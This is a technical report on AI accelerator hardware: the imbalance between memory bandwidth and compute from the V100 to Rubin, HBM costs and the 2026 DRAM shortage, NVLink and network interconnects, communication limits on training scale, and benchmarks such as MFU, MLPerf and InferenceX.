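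The gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth grew most with the V100, whose tensor cores raised the arithmetic rate more than sixfold while bandwidth rose by about a quarter. The gap widened again with the A100 and the H100, but not with the B200, which has 2.3 times the H100's arithmetic rate and 2.4 times its bandwidth. NVIDIA has also narrowed the gap within generations by upgrading only the memory. The H200 is an H100 with 4.8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which lowers the balance point to 206.

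Rubin's figures are preliminary. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) assumes a bandwidth of 16 terabytes per second, which would put the balance point at 250, still below the B200's. However, most of Rubin's added arithmetic is in FP8 and FP4, so the FP16 comparison understates how much bandwidth Rubin needs.

The B300 has the same problem. The B200 does four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in FP16, and each byte holds four times as many numbers, so a program has to use each number equally often in both formats to reach peak speed. The B300 has the same bandwidth as the B200 but does 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second instead of 9,000 trillion, so a program must use each 4-bit number 56% more often than on the B200 to reach peak speed.

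### Generating text for one user and for many

A language model processes a prompt in a single pass, called prefill, and uses each weight for all of the prompt's tokens. It then writes its answer one token at a time, called decoding, and the chip has to read the weights again for every token. As a result, prefill is usually compute-bound, while decoding is usually memory-bound.

Suppose one user runs a 70-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights on an H100. The weights take up 70 gigabytes, so the chip can produce at most

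3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second.

Reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds per token. The arithmetic, about 140 billion operations, would take 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's FP8 peak, so the tensor cores are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving several users in a batch raises total output because the chip reads each weight once for all of them. If the weights were all it had to read, output would rise in proportion to the number of users, up to about 295 users. At that point the arithmetic would take as long as the reading, and the chip would produce about 14,000 tokens per second.

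But the chip also has to read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Patel and Singh give its size as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number.

For Llama 3 70B, with a context of 4,096 tokens and 16-bit numbers, the cache takes up 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 1.3 gigabytes. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it takes up 43 gigabytes. Each user has a separate cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per user.

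The table applies these sizes to the 70-gigabyte model. It assumes that weights and caches can fill all of the memory and that communication between chips takes no time.

| H100s | Context per user (tokens) | Users | Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negligible | 1 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 4,096 | 7 | 42 | 295 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 424 | 42 | 2,223 |
| 8 | 131,072 | 13 | 43 | 69 |

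A single H100 runs out of memory after seven users. Eight H100s sharing one copy of the weights have 570 gigabytes left for caches, so each chip produces 7.5 times as many tokens per second as an H100 working alone. With the longer context, output per chip falls by 97%. At a context of 4,096 tokens, more capacity alone would not help much, because reading the caches limits each H100 to about 2,500 tokens per second no matter how many users fit.

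Actual costs vary just as widely. Matsuoka cites a study in which a million output tokens cost between $0.21 and $15.25 on identical H100s, depending on how busy they were. FLOP/s per dollar can't reflect such differences. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, also counts memory and communication between chips.

### How fast bandwidth has grown

Every major study finds that bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that every two years, over two decades, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware tripled while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and capacity every four. Del Sozzo and colleagues' *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found faster growth. The table converts the three studies' figures to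 annual rates.

| Sample | Arithmetic | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Server hardware over 20 years (Gholami and colleagues) | 1.73x | 1.26x |
| 47 machine-learning chips, 2010–2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.35x (FP32) | 1.18x |
| All NVIDIA data-center GPUs, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.62x (FP16) | 1.23x |
| NVIDIA's top data-center GPU of each year, 2007–2025 (Del Sozzo and colleagues) | 1.69x (FP16) | 1.30x |

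Estimates of bandwidth growth differ partly because they cover different chips. NVIDIA's top GPUs switched to HBM in 2016, but many cheaper ones did not. Epoch AI's data also end before the B200, which has more than twice the H100's bandwidth.

For the top GPUs, FP16 operations per byte of memory bandwidth grew 30.2% a year. Much of this growth came from the introduction of tensor cores. From the V100 to the B200, this ratio rose only 11% a year, so the imbalance is large but has recently grown much more slowly than the long-run trend.

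Launch prices of the top GPUs rose 22.7% a year, so bandwidth per dollar grew only 5.6% a year before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, it takes almost 13 years to double. Capacity per dollar grew 5.8% a year.

Individual chips show the same pattern. The P100 delivered about 128 megabytes per second per dollar at a price of $5,700. The H100 delivered 112 at $30,000, and the GB300 delivers 186 at $43,000. From the P100 to the GB300, bandwidth per dollar rose only 1.45-fold in nine years, while FP16 arithmetic per dollar rose 17-fold. A buyer who mainly generates text for a few users at a time has therefore seen very little of the progress in the usual price-performance figures.

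### How HBM is built

HBM stores data in the same kind of cells as DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks 8 or 12 thin DRAM dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias, which are vertical wires that pass through the silicon. Advanced packaging then places several stacks beside the processor. The short distance and fine wiring leave room for thousands of connections, and these are the source of HBM's speed:

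bandwidth = stacks × connections per stack × bits per second per connection ÷ 8

The H100 has five memory stacks with 1,024 data connections each. Each connection runs at about 5.2 billion bits per second, for a total bandwidth of 3.3 terabytes per second. HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 connections per stack. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) puts the speed of Rubin's connections at 8 to 11.7 billion bits per second. With eight stacks, the total is 16 to 24 terabytes per second, a range that includes both NVIDIA's figure and Matsuoka's.

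HBM is expensive partly because it uses a lot of silicon. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity. The vias take up space on each die, and one faulty layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working, only 89% of 12-layer stacks would work.

The base die and assembly add costs that don't fall when a stack has fewer layers. According to 聯合新聞網's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026), TrendForce expects 8-layer stacks to sell for 10% to 20% more per gigabit than 12-layer stacks in 2027. If prices are proportional to costs, the base die and assembly together cost as much as three to eight DRAM dies.

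### Memory's share of chip costs and the 2026 shortage

In May 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spend on the components of their AI chips.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other components | 15% | 10% |

Estimated total spending on the chips, excluding servers and buildings, rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Contract prices are uncertain, and memory's share could range from 54% to 73% if all the cost estimates were off in the least favorable directions. Matsuoka puts it lower, at 40% to 50%. By either estimate, memory costs several times as much as the logic dies that do the arithmetic, so cheaper transistors can do little to lower the cost of making an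 accelerator.

These figures mostly predate the memory shortage. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), DRAM prices then rose about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third. Together, these increases amount to a nearly fivefold rise in nine months (1.9 × 1.8 × 1.4 ≈ 4.8).

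Prices were still rising at the end of the year, though more slowly. On December 1, 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reported TrendForce's estimate that fourth-quarter contract prices would rise 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for DRAM including HBM. Long-term agreements now cap prices on almost half of all purchases.

HBM prices rose later because buyers negotiate them far in advance. According to TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding* (2025), NVIDIA began talks for its 2026 supply in May 2025, before the surge, when buyers still had more bargaining power. By early 2026, a wafer of server DRAM brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM, according to The Tribune's *Samsung’s HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026), which gave manufacturers a reason to ask for higher HBM prices. Sean reports that TrendForce expects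 the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, and the HBM4 price to rise from at least $2.05 to between $3 and $5.50.

More expensive HBM could raise GPU prices. For a GPU with 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM, the memory would cost about $3,800 at the 2026 average price and $8,500 at the price forecast for 2027. If NVIDIA passed on only the extra $4,700, the price of a $43,000 GPU would rise by 11%. If it also kept its gross margin at 73%, the price would rise by $17,300, or 40%. An 11% increase would cancel about a third of a typical year's gain in performance per dollar, and a 40% increase would cancel all of it. Matsuoka likewise assumes in his scenarios that a lasting shortage would slow the annual improvement in the cost of a FLOP from 25% to 10%.

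Buyers may bear some of the cost by getting less memory per GPU. TrendForce reports that NVIDIA was considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for Rubin Ultra, Rubin's planned successor. This would cut capacity per GPU by a third, but the same supply of DRAM dies could equip 50% more GPUs. Bandwidth could stay the same because each stack would have the same number of connections. FLOP/s per dollar would not reflect the lost capacity, but a company serving long contexts would fit fewer users on each chip.

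TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) makes a widely quoted forecast that DRAM and flash storage will rise from 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows 50%. This forecast needs caution because it implies that spending on everything else would fall by about 9% (1.5 × 32/53 ≈ 0.91). That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's own forecast, cited by Sean, that AI chip shipments will grow 54% in 2027.

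Supply is growing too slowly to end the shortage soon. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in bits, to grow 50% to 60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. The total bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown much faster, at 4.1x a year according to Epoch AI, but only because companies bought many more chips.

### Ways around the memory limit

Developers already have several effective ways to reduce how much data a chip has to read from memory. The simplest is to use larger batches, but this requires enough simultaneous requests and enough memory for all the caches. Waiting to fill a batch also delays responses to users.

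Shorter number formats help even with a single user. At NVFP4's 4.5 bits per number, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to about 39 gigabytes, and the H100's limit rises from 48 to 85 tokens per second. The H100 can't do FP4 arithmetic, but it can store weights in 4 bits and expand them before multiplying, with some loss of accuracy. Developers can also compress the key-value cache, although Matsuoka argues that the best methods are already close to the theoretical limit, which leaves little room for further gains.

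Changes to the attention calculation have saved more memory. In the original transformer, every attention head stores its own keys and values. Llama 3 70B uses grouped-query attention, in which eight heads share one set of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would otherwise be. Multi-query attention shares a single set among all heads and saves even more, but Patel and Singh note that it lowers quality somewhat. DeepSeek's models instead store a compressed version of the keys and values, which makes the cache roughly ten times smaller with comparable or better quality. This design is more complicated, and developers usually have to choose it before training.

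Hardware designers have more radical options. One is to keep the model in SRAM, but a 70-gigabyte model would need about 300 Groq chips.

Processing-in-memory puts simple arithmetic units inside the memory chips, so that fewer weights have to travel to the processor. Patel and Singh consider it the most promising near-term response to the memory limit, as an addition to GPUs. The arithmetic units take up space that could hold data, which is a serious drawback during a memory shortage. Programs also need changes to use the units, which do little for prefill and most training, where large matrix multiplications already use each number many times.

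## Links between chips, from NVLink to data-center networks

Companies spread large models over many chips because a single chip has too little memory and would take too long. Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter model, takes up 1.1 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, almost four times the memory of a Rubin GPU. Training it required about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations (six per active parameter per token), which would take one H100 over 500 years at 40% utilization. But chips that share a model must exchange results, and they do no arithmetic while waiting.

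### What the chips send each other

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, distinguish four ways to divide the work, which developers usually combine.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What crosses the links | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the weights and a share of the training text | Gradients for all the weights | Once per weight update |
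| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each weight matrix | Partial sums | In every layer, forward and backward |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of layers | One vector per token | Wherever one GPU's layers end and another's begin |
| Expert parallelism | Some of a layer's experts | One vector per token | In almost every layer |

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of a layer's many subnetworks, called experts.

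In data and tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of a sum and then needs the total. An all-reduce adds up the parts and sends the result to every GPU. With N GPUs, each one has to receive about 2(N − 1)/N numbers for every number in the result, so the traffic per GPU approaches two numbers as N grows.

Pipeline parallelism sends much less data but can leave GPUs idle while they wait for work from earlier layers. With p groups of layers and a batch split into m pieces, a simple schedule leaves GPUs idle for (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time, or 18% for 8 groups and 32 pieces. Newer schedules can remove this idle time but use about twice as much memory.

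### Computing a layer and exchanging its results

Suppose eight GPUs use tensor parallelism to process 2,048 tokens in one block of a model. The block contains two weight matrices of 12,288 by 49,152 numbers, the dimensions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Each GPU holds an eighth of each matrix, so it performs

2 × 2 × 12,288 × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP.

The result has 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, or 50 megabytes at 16 bits per number. In the all-reduce, each GPU receives 1.75 times that amount, or 88 megabytes. The table compares eight GPUs connected by NVLink with eight that use the network between servers or racks. It assumes peak speeds.

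| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.63 ms | 0.15 ms |
| Exchange over NVLink | 0.20 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Exchange over the network | 1.76 ms | 0.44 ms |

If the Rubin GPUs can't compute during the exchange, they spend about 72% of the time on arithmetic when they exchange data over NVLink and 26% when they use the network. The figures for the H100 are similar, because both links and arithmetic have become faster in later GPUs.

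Using more GPUs does not fix the problem. If all 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack split the block the same way, the arithmetic takes only 0.017 milliseconds, but the exchange still takes 0.066 milliseconds. Splitting the matrices along both dimensions reduces the traffic. NVIDIA says NVLink's switches can also add up partial sums themselves, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that this can roughly halve the data each GPU handles.

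Data parallelism is easier to run over the slower network. If each Rubin GPU holds 2 billion weights and processes 65,536 tokens between updates, the arithmetic takes about 200 milliseconds, while receiving 8 gigabytes of gradients over the network takes 40 milliseconds. Much of that exchange can happen while the GPU is still computing.

Developers therefore try to keep tensor and expert traffic within a rack and send gradients between racks. In an account of training on its GB300 racks, NVIDIA explains that expert traffic occurs in every layer, so small delays add up until adding GPUs no longer increases throughput.

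### How fast the links have improved

NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016 because PCI Express, the standard connection inside computers, was too slow. Epoch AI found that PCI Express bandwidth on machine-learning chips rose only from 32 gigabytes per second in 2011 to 128 in 2023. The H100's NVLink has seven times the 2023 bandwidth.

NVLink bandwidth figures count both directions, so the H100's 900 gigabytes per second is 450 each way. Network card makers count one direction and use bits, so a card rated at 400 gigabits per second moves 50 gigabytes per second each way. The NVLink figures below come from Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*. The network figures are for NVIDIA's own systems, the first of which shared four 100-gigabit cards among eight GPUs. The table lists the NVLink version of the P100, which has an FP16 peak of 21.2 trillion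 operations per second, compared with about 19 trillion for the version without NVLink.

| Year | GPU | NVLink per GPU (GB/s, both directions) | Network per GPU (Gb/s, each way) | NVLink speed relative to network | Dense FP16 operations per byte of NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | P100 | 160 | 50 | 13x | 133 |
| 2017 | V100 | 300 | 50 | 24x | 417 |
| 2020 | A100 | 600 | 200 | 12x | 520 |
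| 2022 | H100 | 900 | 400 | 9x | 1,099 |
| 2024 | B200 | 1,800 | 400 | 18x | 1,250 |
| 2025 | B300 | 1,800 | 800 | 9x | 1,389 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 3,000 | 1,600 | 7.5x | 1,333 |

The next table converts the gains to annual growth. Starting with the V100 leaves out the one-time jump in arithmetic from tensor cores.

| | P100 to Rubin | V100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 arithmetic | 1.69x | 1.47x |
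| Network bandwidth | 1.41x | 1.47x |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.39x | 1.40x |
| NVLink bandwidth | 1.34x | 1.29x |

NVLink has improved the most slowly, while the network has kept pace with 16-bit arithmetic since 2017. The gap between NVLink and arithmetic is larger for shorter number formats. Rubin's FP8 peak is 3.9 times the B200's because Rubin has more and faster tensor cores, but its NVLink is only 1.7 times as fast.

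NVLink bandwidth per dollar has also grown more slowly than memory bandwidth per dollar. An H100 at $30,000 provides 30 megabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth per dollar, and a GB300 at $43,000 provides 42, a gain of 1.4x. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew 1.7x between the same two chips.

In September 2026, NVIDIA lowered Rubin's listed NVLink speed from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second without announcing it, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). Memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second in the same edit. The listed network speed rose by 12.5%, which NVIDIA did not explain. The new figure, 0.45 terabytes per second for both directions combined, equals 1.8 terabits each way. NVIDIA's earlier description of the system gives 1.6 terabits per GPU, plus a separate 800-gigabit data processing unit for every four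 GPUs. That unit adds 0.2 terabits per GPU, which also brings the total to 1.8, so the increase may only reflect NVIDIA now counting it.

### The 72-GPU rack

Until 2024, NVLink usually connected the eight GPUs in one NVIDIA server. The GB200 NVL72 extended it to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Every GPU connects to a set of NVLink switches, so it can reach any other GPU in the rack through a single switch at full speed.

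The connections are copper. Each Blackwell GPU has 18 links, and each link uses two pairs of wires in each direction, so the rack needs 72 × 18 × 4 = 5,184 pairs. When NVIDIA launched the rack, Jensen Huang said that the wires totaled about two miles and that optical connections would have used 20 of the rack's 120 kilowatts.

Copper also limits the size of the rack. A cable loses more of its signal as it gets longer and as the signal's frequency rises. At NVLink's current speeds, a cable without amplifiers works over only a meter or two, so the GPUs and switches have to sit close together. This concentrates so much heat that the racks need liquid cooling.

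Rubin's lower NVLink speed probably results from the same limit. Hardwareluxx reports that NVIDIA could not keep the signal clean enough at 56 gigahertz and went down to 47. That is a 16% reduction, close to the 17% cut in bandwidth. The Rubin rack now has a total NVLink bandwidth of 216 terabytes per second. AMD lists 260 for its competing Helios rack, which also has 72 GPUs.

The copper connections were also hard to make reliable. Ibarra and colleagues write that the GB200's backplane, the panel of wiring at the rear of the rack, caused many problems as production grew. They expect production of Rubin racks to increase faster because NVIDIA has learned from those problems and removed the cables inside the compute trays.

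Public prices give only an upper limit on what the rack's links cost. SemiAnalysis's estimate of a GB200 rack's price exceeds Epoch AI's price for the GPUs alone by about $7,000 to $11,000 per GPU. That difference covers the switches and copper as well as the ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. The GPU's price also includes some of the links' cost, since each Rubin package contains a separate NVLink chiplet, a small die that handles the connections.

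### Google's torus

Google connects far more chips without a switch between every pair. In its TPU v4 system, each chip links directly to six neighbors in a three-dimensional grid. Chips at opposite edges connect to each other, which makes the grid a torus. A full system has 4,096 chips, 16 along each side.

Copper links connect the chips within each block of 64, and optical fibers connect the blocks through optical circuit switches. These switches use tiny mirrors to steer light from one fiber to another without converting it to electricity. Google can move the mirrors to route around a broken block or to give a job a differently shaped group of chips. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that the switches and related optical parts made up less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

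The disadvantage of a torus is that most messages must cross several links. In a ring of 16 chips, a message to a random chip crosses four links on average, so in a torus with three such dimensions it crosses 12. If every chip sends data to every other chip, each byte uses capacity on an average of 12 links, and each chip can send at only a twelfth of its total link speed. In a torus of 64 chips, the average is three links and the limit is a third of total link speed, whereas chips in an NVL72 rack can send to each other at full link speed.

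A torus suits all-reduces better than expert traffic, because all-reduces can pass data from neighbor to neighbor, while expert traffic can go to any chip. It also lets Google build much larger groups, such as the 9,216 chips of an Ironwood system. Comparing only link speed per chip would miss both differences.

### Networking's share of cost and power

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the network connecting servers accounted for 9% to 13% of the cost of developing leading models, or about a fifth of the hardware cost. Their estimate excludes NVLink, which they counted as part of the servers.

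Much of the network's power goes to transceivers, the plug-in modules that convert electrical signals to light. In March 2025, Huang said that a 1.6-terabit transceiver uses 30 watts and costs about $1,000, and that a very large cluster needs six per GPU. That comes to 180 watts and about $6,000 per GPU. NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts per GPU with everything included. The transceivers would use about 7% of the site's power, not counting the switch chips and network cards.

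Co-packaged optics reduce this power by moving the conversion into the switch's package, so the electrical signal travels millimeters instead of crossing a circuit board to a plug-in module. NVIDIA claimed in 2025 that its switches with co-packaged optics were 3.5 times as power-efficient as those with plug-in modules. In a network with three layers of switches, five of each GPU's six transceivers are at the switches and the sixth is at the network card. If the claim applies to those five, their combined power falls by about 107 watts per GPU, from 150 to 43. A site with a fixed power supply could then run about 4% more GPUs.

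By 2026, co-packaged optics had become part of NVIDIA's main product line. The Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch for Rubin systems uses them for traffic between racks. NVLink inside the Rubin rack still runs over copper, so the new optics do not yet remove the limit on the rack's size.

### Does communication limit the size of training runs?

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated how large a training run could get if it had to finish in three months. For H100 servers on a 400-gigabit network, they found that utilization falls noticeably at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. They also found a hard limit at about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which no number of GPUs can overcome, because some steps have to happen one after another:

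1. A model with 100 blocks needs 400 consecutive matrix multiplications per weight update. If starting each one and exchanging its results takes at least 9 microseconds, an update takes 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months leave time for about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per update, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
3. At the commonly recommended 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and training takes 6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

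The weakest assumption is the batch size, the number of tokens per update. Larger batches mean fewer consecutive steps, but beyond some size they stop improving the model much. Both limits grow with the square of the batch size. If useful batch sizes grow as quickly with model size as DeepSeek's researchers found, the point where utilization falls moves from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Because the estimate can shift this much, it is better evidence for what causes the limit than for where the limit lies.

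Faster chips don't automatically raise the limit. In the same simulations, utilization stayed high up to a slightly larger scale with A100s (3 × 10²⁸ FLOP) than with H100s, because a server's arithmetic speed roughly tripled from the A100 to the H100 while its network speed only doubled.

Larger racks should help more. A Rubin rack has about the same ratio of arithmetic to network speed as an H100 server, but its NVLink network connects 36 times as much arithmetic capacity. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, the bandwidth limit grows with the square of that capacity, so it would rise about 1,300-fold, and delays would become the main obstacle. The formula probably overstates the gain, since their full simulation put the limit at 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP even if NVLink connected every H100 in the cluster. For current racks, a limit between 2 × 10²⁸ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP is more plausible.

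Raising the limit further would require shorter delays as well as more bandwidth. In the simulation, cutting all delays tenfold and using NVLink everywhere raised it to 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. NVIDIA has room to shorten its delays, because Blackwell's NVLink delays are several times longer than those of Google's and Amazon's chips, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Rubin reduces them by using fewer back-and-forth messages per transfer.

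The effect of mixture-of-experts models is less clear. The simulated limit for H100s was higher for these models (7 × 10²⁸ FLOP), but the simulation assumed that each token goes to one expert and that all experts are equally busy. Many current models send each token to several experts, which adds traffic.

Actual runs appear to be well below these limits. *Model size scaling в 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that the largest runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and that runs will reach 2 × 10²⁸ by 2028. A run of that size would cost about $39 billion on H100s rented at $2.82 an hour and run at 40% utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a 10³⁰ FLOP run would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so developers are likely to run out of money before they reach the hard limit.

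## Work delivered compared with data-sheet peaks

Waiting for memory, waiting for other chips and inefficient software all keep a chip below its peak speed. For training, the usual measure of what remains is model FLOP utilization (MFU), which divides the arithmetic a model requires by the arithmetic its chips could have done in the same time:

MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens) ÷ (GPUs × seconds × peak FLOP/s)

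DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient example because DeepSeek published all the inputs. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so each GPU averaged about 343 trillion useful operations per second. The GPUs were H800s, which have the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100 but slower links between chips.

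DeepSeek's training throughput was 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, but only 17% of its FP8 peak. DeepSeek trained mostly in FP8, so 17% better reflects how much of the hardware's capability it used. A developer can make utilization look higher by training in 8 bits and dividing by the 16-bit peak. Both figures are slightly too low because the formula behind them leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with each other.

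### Why a faster chip can have lower utilization

Suppose a GPU spends half its time doing arithmetic at peak speed and the other half waiting for data, so its utilization is 50%. Its successor has three times the arithmetic speed, but its memory and links are only 1.5 times as fast. The same job now takes

0.5/3 + 0.5/1.5 = 0.17 + 0.33 = 0.5

of the original time. The job runs twice as fast, and utilization falls to 33%. The buyer is still better off if the new chip costs less than twice as much.

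Shorter number formats also raise a single chip's peak speed more than the work it delivers. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) tracked the training of a GPT-3-sized model on H100s during 2024. Utilization rose from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. If each percentage is a share of that format's own peak, FP8 training was about 1.5 times as fast as BF16 training at the end of the year, although FP8's peak is twice as high.

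New chips also start with immature software. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns that a model designed for Hopper, the H100's generation, might not make full use of Blackwell. Engineers had to rewrite Hopper's kernels, the programs that run on a GPU, because they don't work on Blackwell. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that nobody was yet training the largest models on GB200 racks, because of reliability problems and unfinished software. It calculated that a GB200 had to be 1.6 times as fast as an H100 to match its cost per unit of work.

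Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but its utilization still appears to be lower. CoreWeave, which rents out NVIDIA GPUs in the cloud, trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast on 256 Rubin GPUs as on 256 GB200s. With 72 of each, Rubin was 1.9 times as fast at training the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Rubin's dense FP8 peak is at least 3.5 times the GB200's. If both chips used the same mix of number formats, Rubin's utilization was at most about 77% of the GB200's on the large model and 55% on the small one.

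### MLPerf Training

CoreWeave's results come from MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Participants train a given model to a set quality level, and the score is the time this takes. The fixed target avoids a weakness of MFU. If a model trained in 4 bits needs more tokens to reach the target, the extra tokens lengthen the training time, but MFU counts them as useful work.

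The record times are poor evidence of chip performance, because participants can choose how many chips to use. NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs in November 2025. By June 2026, it had reported a time of 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs. The record fell by 29%, but total GPU time rose from 51,200 to about 57,900 GPU-minutes. Larger groups of chips usually lose some efficiency to communication, so a fair comparison uses equal numbers of chips, as CoreWeave's pairs do.

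Comparable benchmark results are scarce because companies choose which tests to enter. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that only one test in the latest round allowed a clean comparison of three different accelerators at the same count. The scores don't include prices, and the runs are too short to show how often a system fails, which matters a great deal in a training run that lasts months.

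### InferenceX

For inference, speed and cost depend on how many users share a chip. SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off with InferenceX, an open-source benchmark formerly called InferenceMAX. The benchmark raises the number of simultaneous requests in steps and records the chip's total output and the speed each user gets. *About InferenceX* says that SemiAnalysis publishes the settings for every test, links each result to the full log of its run, and reruns tests when the software or configuration changes.

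A chip's cost per token is its hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. The table shows results from SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* for a GB300 rack running Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 family of models in FP4.

| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 10,203 | $0.06 |
| 103 | 1,685 | $0.38 |
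| 143 | 731 | $0.88 |

Generating each user's answer 2.3 times as fast costs about 15 times as much per token, so any comparison of two chips has to use the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis ranks chips at 50 tokens per second per user so that no chip can rank well by serving a huge batch too slowly to be usable.

Even at equal speeds per user, the ratio between two systems varies widely with the speed and model chosen. On the same Kimi models with 4-bit integer weights, SemiAnalysis measured 2.5 times as many tokens per second from a B300 as from an H200 at 40 tokens per second per user, and 2.1 times as many at 75. The B300 costs almost twice as much per hour, so its advantage per dollar was only 1.34x and 1.15x. IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim, based on InferenceX data, that GB300 racks cut the cost per token to as little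 as 1/35 of Hopper's. That figure is for a 72-GPU rack at high speeds per user, where Hopper can barely serve the model. A buyer replacing H200 servers for ordinary chat would probably see a gain closer to the B300's in the SemiAnalysis tests.

Measured gains can exceed every ratio on the data sheet. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* calculates that the GB300's specifications allow at most 1.25 times the GB200's performance per dollar, yet the largest measured gain was 2.31x. The GB300 rack's extra memory let it run a more efficient arrangement of the model that did not fit on the GB200 rack. Gains were smaller at most operating points.

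The dollar figures rely on SemiAnalysis's own estimates of hourly ownership costs, so an error in those estimates would directly affect the ranking. Chipmakers can also tune for the test. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* counts more than 50 changes that partners made to public serving software to target AgentX, the benchmark's newer coding-agent test. Other users also benefit from those changes if their work resembles the test. AgentX replays the request lengths, pauses and branching of recorded Claude Code sessions, so it is closer to real agent traffic than a fixed prompt of 8,000 tokens.

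### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

InferenceX covers only chips that someone has made available for testing. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that instead estimates serving capacity with a model of the hardware. The Russian news account *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes the calculation. Each simulated request comes from an AI agent with 262,000 tokens already in its key-value cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. A chip's score reflects how many such requests it can serve at once. The score depends on arithmetic speed, memory capacity and bandwidth, links between chips, and support for short number formats.

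By this measure, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, and one Rubin GPU has the capacity of about 2.2 GB300s, or nearly 18 H200s.

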